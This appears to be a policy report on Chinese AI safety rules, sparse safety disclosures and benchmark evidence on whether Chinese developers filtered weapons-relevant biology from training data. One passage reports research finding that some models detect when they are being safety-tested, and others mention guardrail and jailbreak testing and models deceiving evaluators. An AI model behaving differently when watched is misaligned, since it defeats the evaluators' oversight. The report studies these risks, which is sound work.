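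China's leaders might also be alarmed if someone showed that a model could help develop a new pathogen or chemical agent. Webster argues that even then, officials could let open releases continue but require companies to exclude key information from training data or train stronger refusals. Officials may also believe they have time, because new dangers would probably appear in the United States first. Webster cites a common Silicon Valley estimate that the leading Chinese open models were roughly six months behind the best American ones in August 2026.

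In a speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, but also for security, controllability and better safeguards against loss of control. Webster reads this as an unresolved tension rather than a decision in favour of open weights. He also warns against assuming that the state is behind every closed release, since a company may keep its best model closed for commercial reasons.

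### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers models deployed abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not foreign users' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The controls would therefore apply when a model leaves its developer's servers, which is also when hosted guardrails stop working.

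Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers falls outside the controls, and new open-source exports would qualify for simplified licensing. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes the licences for open-source releases as automatic. It also cites a 22 October announcement, by a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas. Registration gives officials a record of what companies release, but if licences really are automatic, officials have little occasion to examine what information a model can provide.

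The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, such as by systems that write and modify malicious software on their own. Other parts of the draft protect state secrets and industrial advantage. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports a proposed ban on exporting the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, along with agents that serve defence or core government work. The wider list also adds pathogenic microbiology technology under biomedicine. A model trained on published papers about pathogens would not obviously fall under any of these entries.

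### Content control or catastrophic risk

The binding texts strongly support the reading that these rules exist to control political and social content. The largest keyword quotas are for "socialist core values", the compulsory refusal questions concern politics, public morals and discrimination, and the only sentence about biological and chemical weapons was removed in 2025. Sheehan and Singer also see control over politically sensitive content as the main reason for China's binding AI rules so far, and do not expect that to change.

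The other reading is that the rules are moving towards catastrophic risks. The evidence is the advice to exclude weapons data, the growing attention to open weights in version 2.0, and the draft export controls' aim of preventing misuse, all of which are guidance or proposals. Sheehan and Singer also see these concerns as a real development, and expect China to turn guidance into binding standards faster than the United States does. TC260 published a draft plan of standards four months after the first framework, and standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force within about a year. But the 2025 standard, published seven months after the first framework, left out the framework's advice on weapons data.

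For now, the first reading describes the law better, and the second describes how it could develop. Adding a weapons category to the appendix would be simple in principle, because the reference methods already call for a keyword list longer than EleutherAI's, classifiers, and a way to check the results.

However, the existing thresholds would not suit such a category, because they allow a few per cent of bad text and hazardous papers are much rarer than that. If one document in a thousand contained dangerous technical detail and the developer removed none of them, a sample of 4,000 would contain about four. The human check allows up to 160, so the unfiltered data would pass.

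## How often safety results are published

Under Chinese rules, a company can test its model, send the results to regulators and publish none of them. Risk disclosure means publishing, for a named model, which dangers the developer tested for, how it tested and what it found. Several other kinds of published results look similar but give readers less information about danger.

A capability report lists scores on useful tasks. DeepSeek, for example, reported that R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The score suggests considerable scientific knowledge, but GPQA does not measure whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

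A general safety score measures how a model handles a broad mix of harmful requests, from fraud to self-harm. Outsiders can produce these scores as well as developers. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines four public evaluations with the company's own test of whether models still refuse when users try common adversarial techniques. Models score well by refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Any such average can hide a specific weakness, because a model that refuses every request about fraud but answers the few about pathogens may still score well.

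A dangerous-capability test measures how much a model could contribute to one kind of harm, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, so a higher score means a more dangerous model. A full system card reports a model's results on these tests, along with general safety scores, a description of the safeguards and the developer's reasons for considering the release acceptable. Several leading Western developers regularly publish such documents, though no widely used standard sets their contents.

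### The SemiAnalysis count

In October 2026 the California research firm SemiAnalysis published a count of safety disclosures by nine Chinese developers: Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Z.ai. It reviewed 857 models they released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report.

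| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A published safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| A result available at or before launch (included in the 31) | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

That leaves 13 releases in neither group, presumably because the company had published something about safety but no result for that particular model.

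SemiAnalysis used a lenient standard for what counted as a safety result. According to Antipov (2026), in the Russian security press article *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, SemiAnalysis accepted specific results on harmful answers, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities if they belonged to an identifiable version of a model, so a refusal rate with no mention of weapons would count. Of the nine documents available at launch, four described the model's behavioral safety and only three included tests of cyber or biological capabilities. For another 16 models, developers published results after release, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349.

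The percentages depend on what counts as a release. DeepSeek published R1 together with six smaller models trained on R1's answers. A safety report on R1 alone covers one release in seven if each model counts separately, but gives full coverage if all seven count as a single family. Alibaba publishes each generation of Qwen in many sizes, which has a similar effect. Counting only flagships could produce a very different percentage, and would better reflect reporting on the models most likely to be dangerous.

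The long period also lowers the percentage, since few developers anywhere tested for dangerous capabilities in 2021. But old models cannot be the main reason it is low. SemiAnalysis found no published results for 93% of reasoning models such as R1, almost the same share as for all releases, and Chinese companies have released reasoning models in large numbers only since about the end of 2024. Small variants may still explain part of the low percentage, because many reasoning models also come in several sizes.

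Between 2021 and mid-September 2026, nine companies, including some of China's largest technology groups, together published nine sets of safety results at launch. Only three of these covered cyber or biological capabilities, regardless of how the releases are grouped.

SemiAnalysis reviewed only Chinese companies, so its 3.6% figure doesn't show how far they lag behind American ones. American developers also release small variants and minor updates, many of which might not meet the same criterion. The search covered only published results, and developers could have tested any of the 813 models without announcing it.

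### How Alibaba and DeepSeek compare with Western developers

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) compares companies across countries, though on transparency in general. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each disclosure that met its criteria. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, against an average of 41. The index had not included either company before.

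The five open-weight developers averaged higher transparency scores than the eight closed ones, but their scores varied widely. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all finished in the bottom half, and Meta's score had fallen 29 points since the previous year. IBM, which also publishes weights, scored 95, the highest total in the index's three editions.

On data, the graders gave Alibaba only three of the first 16 points. According to Stanford CRFM, it earned them for naming the models that wrote its synthetic training text, explaining that text's purpose and stating the size of its training data. It earned none for information on its web crawling, public datasets, licensed data or human annotators. DeepSeek had described V3's data, but Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* found that the description did not distinguish pages DeepSeek had crawled from existing public datasets, for example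 for e-books.

The totals are a weak guide to risk disclosure because they combine points for testing a model's dangers with points for matters such as annotators' pay. A company could therefore raise its total considerably without publishing any safety tests. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that releasing a model openly does not guarantee transparency about risk assessment, computing power or later use.

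How the graders collected evidence may also have affected the results. Seven companies, all outside China, prepared their own reports for the index. The Stanford team compiled the reports for Alibaba and DeepSeek from public documents, as it did for Anthropic, Mistral and two others. A company that prepares its own report can add missing details when it sees the questions, while the others get credit only for what the graders find.

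American companies scored higher on average, mainly because they disclosed more about how people used their models and how the companies dealt with the consequences. But two of them, xAI and Midjourney, shared the lowest score, 14. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which used evidence up to November 2025, found that even the strongest companies lacked independent oversight and that the rest were far behind on basic transparency.

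### DeepSeek's safety evaluation of R1

DeepSeek's R1 has the most detailed published safety evaluation among the Chinese releases discussed here. The evaluation appeared with the R1 paper in *Nature* in September 2025, almost eight months after DeepSeek released the weights. At least part of it was done after the release, because DeepSeek took some of the scores from a public leaderboard in April 2025.

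DeepSeek first compared R1 with other models on six public sets of safety questions, covering subjects such as scams, child abuse, suicide, discrimination and violence. One set also measures whether a model refuses harmless requests. R1 averaged 95.0 out of 100 with DeepSeek's hosted guardrail and 85.9 without it, compared with 94.6 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 93.6 for OpenAI's o1.

The whole difference comes from HarmBench, the only one of the six for which DeepSeek gave separate scores with and without the guardrail. R1 scored 89.3 with it and 35.0 without it. DeepSeek attributed R1's poor performance to requests involving copyright, such as writing out song lyrics. But R1 also did much worse without the guardrail on DeepSeek's own test, which covered many other subjects.

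For that test, DeepSeek divided harmful content into 28 subjects within four groups. Its staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese on each subject and translated them into English, making 1,120 in all. OpenAI's GPT-4o then judged whether each answer was unsafe, safe or a bare refusal. DeepSeek reported that these judgments agreed with human ones more than 95% of the time in a sample. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the following results:

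| Subject of the questions | Unsafe answers, R1 alone | Unsafe answers with guardrail | Refusals, R1 alone | Refusals with guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 19.7% | 9.1% | 3.8% | 17.2% |
| Illegal and criminal behavior | 28.9% | 6.6% | 8.6% | 39.1% |
| Harm to people | 32.5% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 29.0% |
| Moral and ethical issues | 16.9% | 6.9% | 0.6% | 13.1% |
| All questions | 25.2% | 8.5% | 5.6% | 27.3% |

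R1 alone gave unsafe answers to about 280 of the 1,120 questions, compared with about 95 when the guardrail was used. Someone who downloads the weights gets R1 without the guardrail. Because DeepSeek published both results, readers can see how much of its service's safety came from the guardrail, which a single score for the website would not have shown.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave unsafe answers to 10.7% of the questions and GPT-4o to 22.0%, but those figures include any guardrails their developers had in place, which makes them harder to compare with R1's. DeepSeek's own V3 is a fairer comparison. Without a guardrail, V3 gave unsafe answers to 17.6% of the questions and R1 to 25.2%, so the further training that made R1 better at reasoning left it less safe on this test.

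The evaluation provides little information about weapons. The group on illegal behavior includes violence, terrorism, drug manufacturing and cybercrime, but DeepSeek's description of the 28 subjects does not mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some terrorism questions may have concerned these weapons, and HarmBench contains some requests about chemical and biological weapons, but DeepSeek reported no separate result for either. The gap is notable because DeepSeek's guardrail already covered dangerous biochemicals.

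These tests also measure only what R1 will say. DeepSeek published results from public benchmarks and in-house questions. It did not report asking specialists to judge whether R1's answers would help someone through a difficult laboratory step, or giving R1 practical biology problems with its refusals switched off. Its tests in other languages and against jailbreaks used extended versions of the same in-house questions.

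### What the newest flagships report

According to SemiAnalysis, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, from August 2026, came closer than other Chinese models to having a dangerous-capability evaluation at launch. Z.ai published the model's scores on CyberGym and ExploitBench, which test how well a model finds or exploits software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 trailed only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench among the models Z.ai tested. Z.ai then held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

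Unlike R1's evaluation, these scores give readers some information about a specific danger. They are also good advertising, because the skill that lets a model exploit a flaw also helps a company find flaws in its own software. At about the same time, Z.ai opened a website to publicize more than 2,400 security flaws that it says its models found. Knowledge of how to grow a dangerous virus has no comparable sales value, which may be one reason cyber scores have appeared first.

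Kimi K3, Qwen3.8 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro also came out during the period SemiAnalysis reviewed. Therefore, at most three launch documents for Chinese releases in that period, including these models, contained cyber or biological tests.

The count ended too early to include Kimi K3.1 Pro, Qwen4-Max or GLM-5.4. Moonshot has stated a limit on cyberattack skills and Z.ai has promised an assessment of GLM-5.4, but neither counts as risk disclosure without the test results. In its December 2026 framework, DeepSeek promises to include safety statements in its model cards, which could make disclosure more regular.

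### Why companies publish so little

Competition gives companies a reason to launch first and write up their tests later. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post in which Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, wrote that if he slowed down, other companies' models would advance anyway, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". Liu was explaining why he kept working on AI, not why DeepSeek withheld safety results, but the median delay of 42 days would fit a rush to launch.

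Fear of helping rivals is a less convincing explanation for withholding safety results. Chinese developers publish long descriptions of their models' designs and training methods, which competitors can copy, and a refusal rate reveals much less. American companies also compete fiercely, yet several regularly publish system cards. Competition may tempt companies to skip disclosure, but other pressures must also affect whether they do.

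Cost could be a serious obstacle to testing for biological weapons risks, which may require specialists and secure facilities, but it is a poor explanation for the absence of general safety scores. DeepSeek estimated that the computing needed to develop R1 and its forerunner R1-Zero from V3 cost $294,000, assuming each chip rented for $2 an hour. Running 1,120 questions through the finished model would cost very little by comparison. A company that has prepared its model for official approval will also have already tested it on a large set of questions.

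A stronger explanation is that the law requires developers to send those results to officials. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes safety assessment reports of more than 100 pages that cover the sources of training data and the security measures. Companies have made more than 6,000 filings, including 67 by Alibaba and three by DeepSeek. A developer that has met this requirement has little legal reason to prepare another report for the public. DeepSeek's published test shows the influence of the official rules, since both cover discrimination, privacy, trade secrets and intellectual property.

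The filing system does not explain why weapons tests are missing, because the official assessment does not require them. In September 2026 TC260 published version 3.0 of its AI safety framework, which mentions AI systems that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or escape from isolated computers. Antipov notes that the framework sets no compulsory thresholds for the most powerful models.

Voluntary promises have not filled this gap. DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed AI Safety Commitments in December 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 but did not publish its safety evaluation until that September.

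Some companies may be running dangerous-capability tests without saying so. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* cites an anonymous source who said that DeepSeek runs such tests before each new release. The essay puts the chance that DeepSeek's internal tests are state of the art at less than one in five. Neither the source's claim nor the estimate is conclusive. If the source is right, DeepSeek has results that it could publish with almost no extra work and is choosing not to.

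Open-weight developers can also leave testing to others. Anyone with the right hardware can examine the weights without the company's permission or guardrail. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has published five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025, according to Just Security. Independent testers have less reason than a developer to make the model look good.

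A good result in an outside test may overstate a model's safety in ordinary use if the model behaves better when it detects a test. Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could detect when they were being evaluated, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Developers' own tests can have the same problem, but developers can compare a model's behavior with its training records, which outsiders do not have. Outsiders also usually start testing after the weights are public, too late for an alarming result to stop the release.

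## What the models know about weapons, and what that says about filtering

A model should do badly on questions about weapons-relevant biology if its developer removed that material from the training data. The DeepSeek and Qwen models that researchers tested in 2025 did well on such questions. How much this reveals about filtering depends on what the tests measure and how a filtered model would score.

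### Knowing and telling

How much a model knows about dangerous biology and how often it refuses to share that knowledge can vary independently. The Shanghai AI Laboratory measured both in 18 models for *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, one of the 18, can use the same weights either to reason step by step before answering or to reply at once. Turning reasoning off barely changed its score on the WMDP biology questions, from 83.4% to 82.9%, but more than doubled its refusal rate on a separate set of openly dangerous biology questions, from 35.7% to 79.1%.

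Refusals can also make a model appear less knowledgeable than it is. Anthropic's Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions in a test on especially dangerous human pathogens by SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, but outscored nearly every other model on the questions it did answer. SecureBio therefore calculates a separate score for answered questions alone. This helps, but the score can still be skewed because a model may refuse the hardest or most hazardous questions. In April 2026, SecureBio tested early versions of GPT-5.5 without OpenAI's biological content filter.

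### How testers measure knowledge

WMDP covers biology, chemistry and cyber knowledge. Each question has four options, so random answers would score about 25%. If a model reliably answers a share *k* of the questions correctly and picks at random on the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 85% then corresponds to reliably answering 80% of the questions, and a score of 40% to reliably answering 20%.

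Real models guess better than that. EleutherAI found that always choosing the longest option gives 46% on the biology questions. It also showed three models the options without the questions, and they scored between 50% and 55%. All three answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly, nearly a third of the test. EleutherAI made a harder version by dropping those 405, and another version in which the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others.

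The published WMDP benchmark leaves out the most sensitive information. A high score therefore shows that a model can answer questions about the science surrounding dangerous pathogens, not that it could supply a working procedure. The Shanghai laboratory points out that GPT-4 answered 60% to 75% of WMDP correctly, although earlier studies found that a range of models gave people no significant advantage over using the internet alone.

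Laboratory-troubleshooting tests come closer to practical work. In BioLP-Bench, the model reads a laboratory procedure and has to find a deliberately inserted error that would make the experiment fail. ProtocolQA tests similar skills with multiple-choice questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, has 322 questions, some with images, about methods that could be used for both medicine and weapons. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. A year later, an early version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test.

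Even these tests measure only written answers. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* contrasts biology with hacking, where a model can act directly on computers. Someone making a biological weapon has to obtain materials, get access to equipment and do the laboratory work. SecureBio therefore expects danger to increase along a spectrum rather than at a clear threshold.

General science tests such as GPQA Diamond are the weakest proxy for weapons knowledge, because a developer could remove every paper on dangerous pathogens from the training data without lowering the score much.

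| Test | Format | Score of human experts | Main weakness as evidence about weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 1,273 questions with four options | 60.5% | Models can guess many answers, and the most sensitive facts are absent |
| WMDP chemistry | 408 questions with four options | 43.3% | Also a proxy, with multiple-choice answers |
| ProtocolQA | Multiple choice on failed experiments | 79.0% | Recognizing a remedy is easier than finding one |
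| BioLP-Bench | Finding an inserted error, 800 cases | 38.4% | Covers ordinary laboratory procedures, and only on paper |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 questions on practical virology | 22.1% | Excludes overtly hazardous methods and hands-on skill |
| GPQA Diamond | Advanced questions in three sciences | Not comparable | Hardly touches weapons |

A model that scores "better than experts" on WMDP has outscored only two specialists, who answered questions across a very wide field without outside resources.

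### Scores for the models of 2024 and 2025

The Shanghai laboratory's assessment ended on 10 July 2025, so its results describe models that are now several generations old. It covered two DeepSeek models, six Qwen models and ten from Western companies. All of them took the tests under the same software settings. These are some of the results, in percent correct, with reasoning switched on for Qwen3-32B and off for Claude Sonnet 4:

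| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry | ProtocolQA | BioLP-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 86.3 | 78.9 | 76.9 | 20.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version) | 84.4 | 77.2 | 48.1 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.4 | 67.2 | 63.0 | 18.9 |
| QwQ-32B (Alibaba's reasoning model) | 82.2 | 69.6 | 57.4 | 21.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 81.3 | 64.5 | 39.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.5 | 53.7 | 19.4 | 8.9 |
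| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 85.1 | 69.4 | 45.4 | 12.0 |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 8B | 71.6 | 53.2 | 46.3 | 2.3 |
| OpenAI's o4-mini | 87.7 | 71.8 | 64.8 | 45.1 |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 | 83.0 | 64.7 | 63.9 | 44.6 |

All 18 models beat the human experts on both parts of WMDP, including Qwen2.5-7B, which can run on a good personal computer. The Chinese models' scores are close to those of Western models of similar ability.

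Results on the troubleshooting tests were more mixed. R1 had the highest ProtocolQA score of all 18 models, about two points below the experts. But on BioLP-Bench it scored 20.9%, just over half the experts' 38.4%, and no Chinese model did much better. Only o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 beat the experts on that test. Format may explain part of the gap between R1's two results, because ProtocolQA is multiple choice and BioLP-Bench is not. In mid-2025, the leading Chinese models had roughly the same textbook knowledge of hazardous biology as the leading American ones, but were much worse at finding an unmarked fault in an experiment.

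The laboratory also gave the models 454 openly harmful chemistry questions. Qwen2.5-72B refused 1.3% of them, DeepSeek-V3 3.3% and R1 18.5%. Some American models also had low refusal rates, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash at 4.2% and GPT-4o at 10.4%. The small Llama 3.1 8B refused 92.7%, even though it knew less chemistry than almost any other model in the study.

Refusal rates depend heavily on the choice of questions. On another set of 600 hazardous chemistry prompts, Qwen2.5-72B refused 53.8% and V3 refused 47.6%. So the very low refusal rates do not mean that these models answered almost every dangerous chemistry question.

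From these results, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* concludes that most of the models might have reached its "yellow zone" for biology and chemistry, where it recommends stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. None had crossed a red line. The biology rating averages a model's error rates on two knowledge tests with its refusal rates on two sets of harmful questions, so it doesn't separate what a model knows from what it is willing to answer. V3 scores about 29% for safety and Llama 3.1 405B about 48%. Llama did slightly better on WMDP biology and clearly better at predicting whether proteins are toxic, but it was rated safer because it refused far more often.

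The laboratory warned that its tests could understate the danger. Its researchers put limited effort into drawing out the models' best performance, and they had no access to the Virology Capabilities Test. They published version 1.5 of the assessment in February 2026 as *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

### What is known about newer models

For DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3 and the GLM-5 series, the published evidence is less direct. In April 2026, CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cyber skills, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics (CAISI, 2026). It called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. None of the benchmarks specifically tests knowledge of weapons. The closest are GPQA Diamond and FrontierScience, which consists of olympiad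 problems and research-style tasks in physics, chemistry and biology.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | OpenAI GPT-5.5 | Anthropic Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90% | 96% | 91% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74% | 79% | 72% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 71% | 46% |
| PortBench (software engineering) | 44% | 78% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 79% | 63% |

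CAISI estimated the lag with a method from educational testing. The method assigns each model one ability level and each task one difficulty level, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the gap between them. The estimated ability scores were 800 for V4 Pro and 1260 for GPT-5.5. On CAISI's scale, every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 should solve more than 90% of tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time. CAISI fitted trend lines to the scores of the leading American and Chinese models to express the lag in months.

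CAISI's single ability level does not show how uneven V4 Pro's results are. As the table shows, the model is close to the leaders in science and far behind in hacking and abstract reasoning. CAISI gave the five subjects equal weight, and a different weighting would change the lag. It also estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from only some of the challenges. Outsiders can't check results on PortBench because CAISI has not published it, although keeping it secret also stops developers from training on the questions. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, which answers the suspicion that it picked tests on which a Chinese model did badly.

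Other estimates of the lag are smaller. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 was about level with American models that were then two months old. Against Moloch's *AI Radar #28* reports that the research group Epoch AI found open models about four months behind on its combined index, but considers that estimate too short because open models do worse on long, complex tasks than on benchmarks. For biology knowledge, the eight-month estimate could easily be too long, given how close V4 Pro came on the science tests.

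Even if V4 Pro is eight months behind, CAISI's comparison would put it about level with GPT-5. GPT-5 came out after o3, which had already outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their specialities. If V4 Pro's practical biology has kept pace with its general ability, it would match or exceed o3 on such questions. This inference calls for caution, because in the 2025 results R1 matched American models on WMDP but fell far behind them on BioLP-Bench.

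Evaluations of other recent models concentrate on overall ability and hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In a later CAISI evaluation, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, higher than GLM-5.2. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on cyberattacks and planned to do the same with Kimi K3. AISI also reports that the leading models it has tested now outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments, but this result describes leading models as a group. CAISI's biology safeguard test measures refusals rather than knowledge.

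Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organization, tracks biological and chemical risks more regularly. Its platform initially covered models from 15 developers, including DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google, according to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*. Concordia AI launched a second version in July 2026. The following month, a headline in its *AI Safety in China* reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. But a risk index is not a test score for knowledge, and the reported increase does not show which Chinese models have gained biological knowledge. The argument about filtering therefore still depends mainly on the 2025 scores.

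### How a filtered model scores

EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* experiment offers the best yardstick, because its models differed only in their training data. The stricter filter in the table used the keyword list alone, and the preferred one added the classifier near the end of training. EleutherAI also tested several well-known open models of similar size on the same questions. The scores are percentages:

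| Model | WMDP biology, all questions | Without the 405 guessable questions | Each answer rated separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI 6.9B, unfiltered | 52.8 | 43.2 | 36.3 |
| EleutherAI 6.9B, preferred filter | 41.2 | 33.9 | 26.8 |
| EleutherAI 6.9B, stricter filter | 39.9 | 34.7 | 24.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B (Google) | 61.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B (Allen Institute for AI) | 67.3 | 58.3 | 42.9 |
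| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (Meta) | 72.4 | 64.6 | 46.3 |

Filtering lowered the score on the full test by about 12 points, but the filtered models still scored well above the 25% expected by chance. Much of their remaining score came from guessable questions. When the models had to rate each answer separately, the filtered versions scored at about chance. Filtering barely affected general knowledge. On MMLU, a broad academic exam, the unfiltered model scored 44.9%, the preferred filtered version 44.8% and the stricter one 43.2%.

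EleutherAI tested whether the filtered models scored lower merely because they had less practice with multiple-choice questions. It gave the unfiltered model and the preferred filtered model extra training on nearly 100,000 harmless questions in that format. Both gained about two points on the harder version of WMDP, and the gap between them remained.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models on the biology papers WMDP is based on. This ran for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, and took around 17 hours on two high-end chips. The filtered models improved but still scored below the original unfiltered model. By contrast, a model that had learned the material and was then trained to suppress it recovered after only a little retraining. It even recovered after training on ordinary Wikipedia text, which had no such effect on the filtered models.

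Seventeen hours is a short time, and someone who can retrain a model for an hour can probably do it for a week. EleutherAI argues that good data would be harder to obtain than computing time, since WMDP's papers and questions cost more than $200,000 to assemble. Filtering does not stop a model from using hazardous papers supplied in the prompt. Suppression training made models worse at using them, but no combination of defenses withstood retraining combined with supplied documents.

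Filtering for other kinds of harmful text was less effective. EleutherAI tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another research group, one of them trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content. The filtered model was only slightly harder to retrain to answer harmful requests, and it was more likely than the other to produce harmful answers when the prompt contained examples of them. EleutherAI suspects that filtering works well against precise facts that appear in few documents, but not against a general tone or willingness to help. If so, the content-compliance filtering that Chinese rules require would do little to lower a model's WMDP score.

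### The case that the developers did not filter

The argument that these companies left hazardous knowledge in their training data has three premises. The companies do not mention removing it in their reports, a developer that had removed it would say so, and the companies' models score far above models that were filtered.

The reports support the claim that the developers don't mention filtering out weapons knowledge, although Alibaba's unexplained "safety" label could refer to such knowledge. But the reports cover only particular models, and DeepSeek could still be using an older filter that it did not describe again.

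The assumption that a developer would announce such filtering is the weakest part of the case. EleutherAI blames secrecy about pretraining on competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits, and the same concerns could keep a developer from disclosing a filter. Western companies filter with little public explanation. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* reports that the group supplied leading laboratories with datasets and lists of dangerous biological topics for pretraining filters.

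DeepSeek and Alibaba are also quiet about safety in general. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that four of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 assessment did not answer its survey: DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Mistral. Because DeepSeek and Alibaba disclose little about any safety measure, their silence about filtering is weaker evidence that they don't filter.

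But secrecy better explains why a developer would withhold the details of its filtering than why it wouldn't mention filtering at all. OpenAI was able to say that it had removed CBRN material from the training data for gpt-oss without revealing anything useful to a rival. DeepSeek described R1's guardrail at length, including its rule about dangerous biochemicals, so it might well have mentioned a training-data filter for the same subject if it had used one. It would have had a reason to do so after September 2024, when China's own safety framework recommended excluding such data.

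A developer's silence about filtering is strong evidence that it did not filter only if disclosure is normal, which it is not among AI developers. Suppose the initial estimate of the chance that a developer filtered is 30%, and developers that did not filter never claim they did. If nine out of ten developers that filter would mention it, silence lowers the estimate to about 4%. If only two out of ten would, silence lowers it to about 26%. The 30% is invented, but the contrast does not depend much on it.

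The test scores are better evidence if the comparison is fair. Qwen2.5-7B scored 73.5% on WMDP biology, while EleutherAI's preferred filtered model, which is nearly the same size, scored 41.2%. Filtering cannot account for most of that 32-point gap, because EleutherAI's unfiltered model scored only 52.8%. EleutherAI trained the unfiltered model on far less text than commercial models are trained on and did not try to make it competitive.

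A fairer comparison is with Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 71.6% in the Shanghai study and 72.4% in EleutherAI's tests. This close agreement suggests that scores from the two studies are roughly comparable. Qwen2.5-7B, which is about the same size, scored slightly higher. If a filter had lowered its score by the 12 points that EleutherAI measured, an unfiltered version would have scored about 85%, as much as a Llama model with more than 50 times as many parameters. By the same reasoning, an unfiltered DeepSeek-V3 would have scored about 96%, well above any of the 18 models in the Shanghai study. Both scores are possible, but a simpler explanation is that these models learned from the literature that EleutherAI removed.

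This reasoning assumes that filtering has the same effect on much larger projects, which nobody has shown. EleutherAI's keyword list caught about 98% of the relevant papers in a test. V3's training data was about 27 times larger than EleutherAI's, so a similar filter that missed hazardous documents at the same rate would have left in about 27 times as many. Larger models may also work out answers from ordinary biology, or learn them from textbooks and answers written by other models. A developer could therefore have filtered in good faith and still released a model with a high score.

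An even more serious objection is that a high WMDP score doesn't show whether a company removed a narrow range of material or none. WMDP leaves out the most dangerous information, so a developer that removed only detailed production methods could score almost the same as before. Western models' scores are consistent with this. EleutherAI lists Google and Anthropic among the developers that have publicly mentioned filtering harmful content, yet Gemma 3 4B scored 61.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 83.0% on WMDP biology.

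The evidence makes it likely that neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba had effectively removed the biology covered by WMDP from the models tested in 2025, though they may have filtered some data. The case is weaker for chemistry because EleutherAI did not train a chemistry-filtered model for comparison. Strong general science scores add little evidence about V4, Kimi K3, GLM-5.4 and Qwen4, so outsiders have to rely mostly on the developers' silence and the assumption that their practices have not changed.

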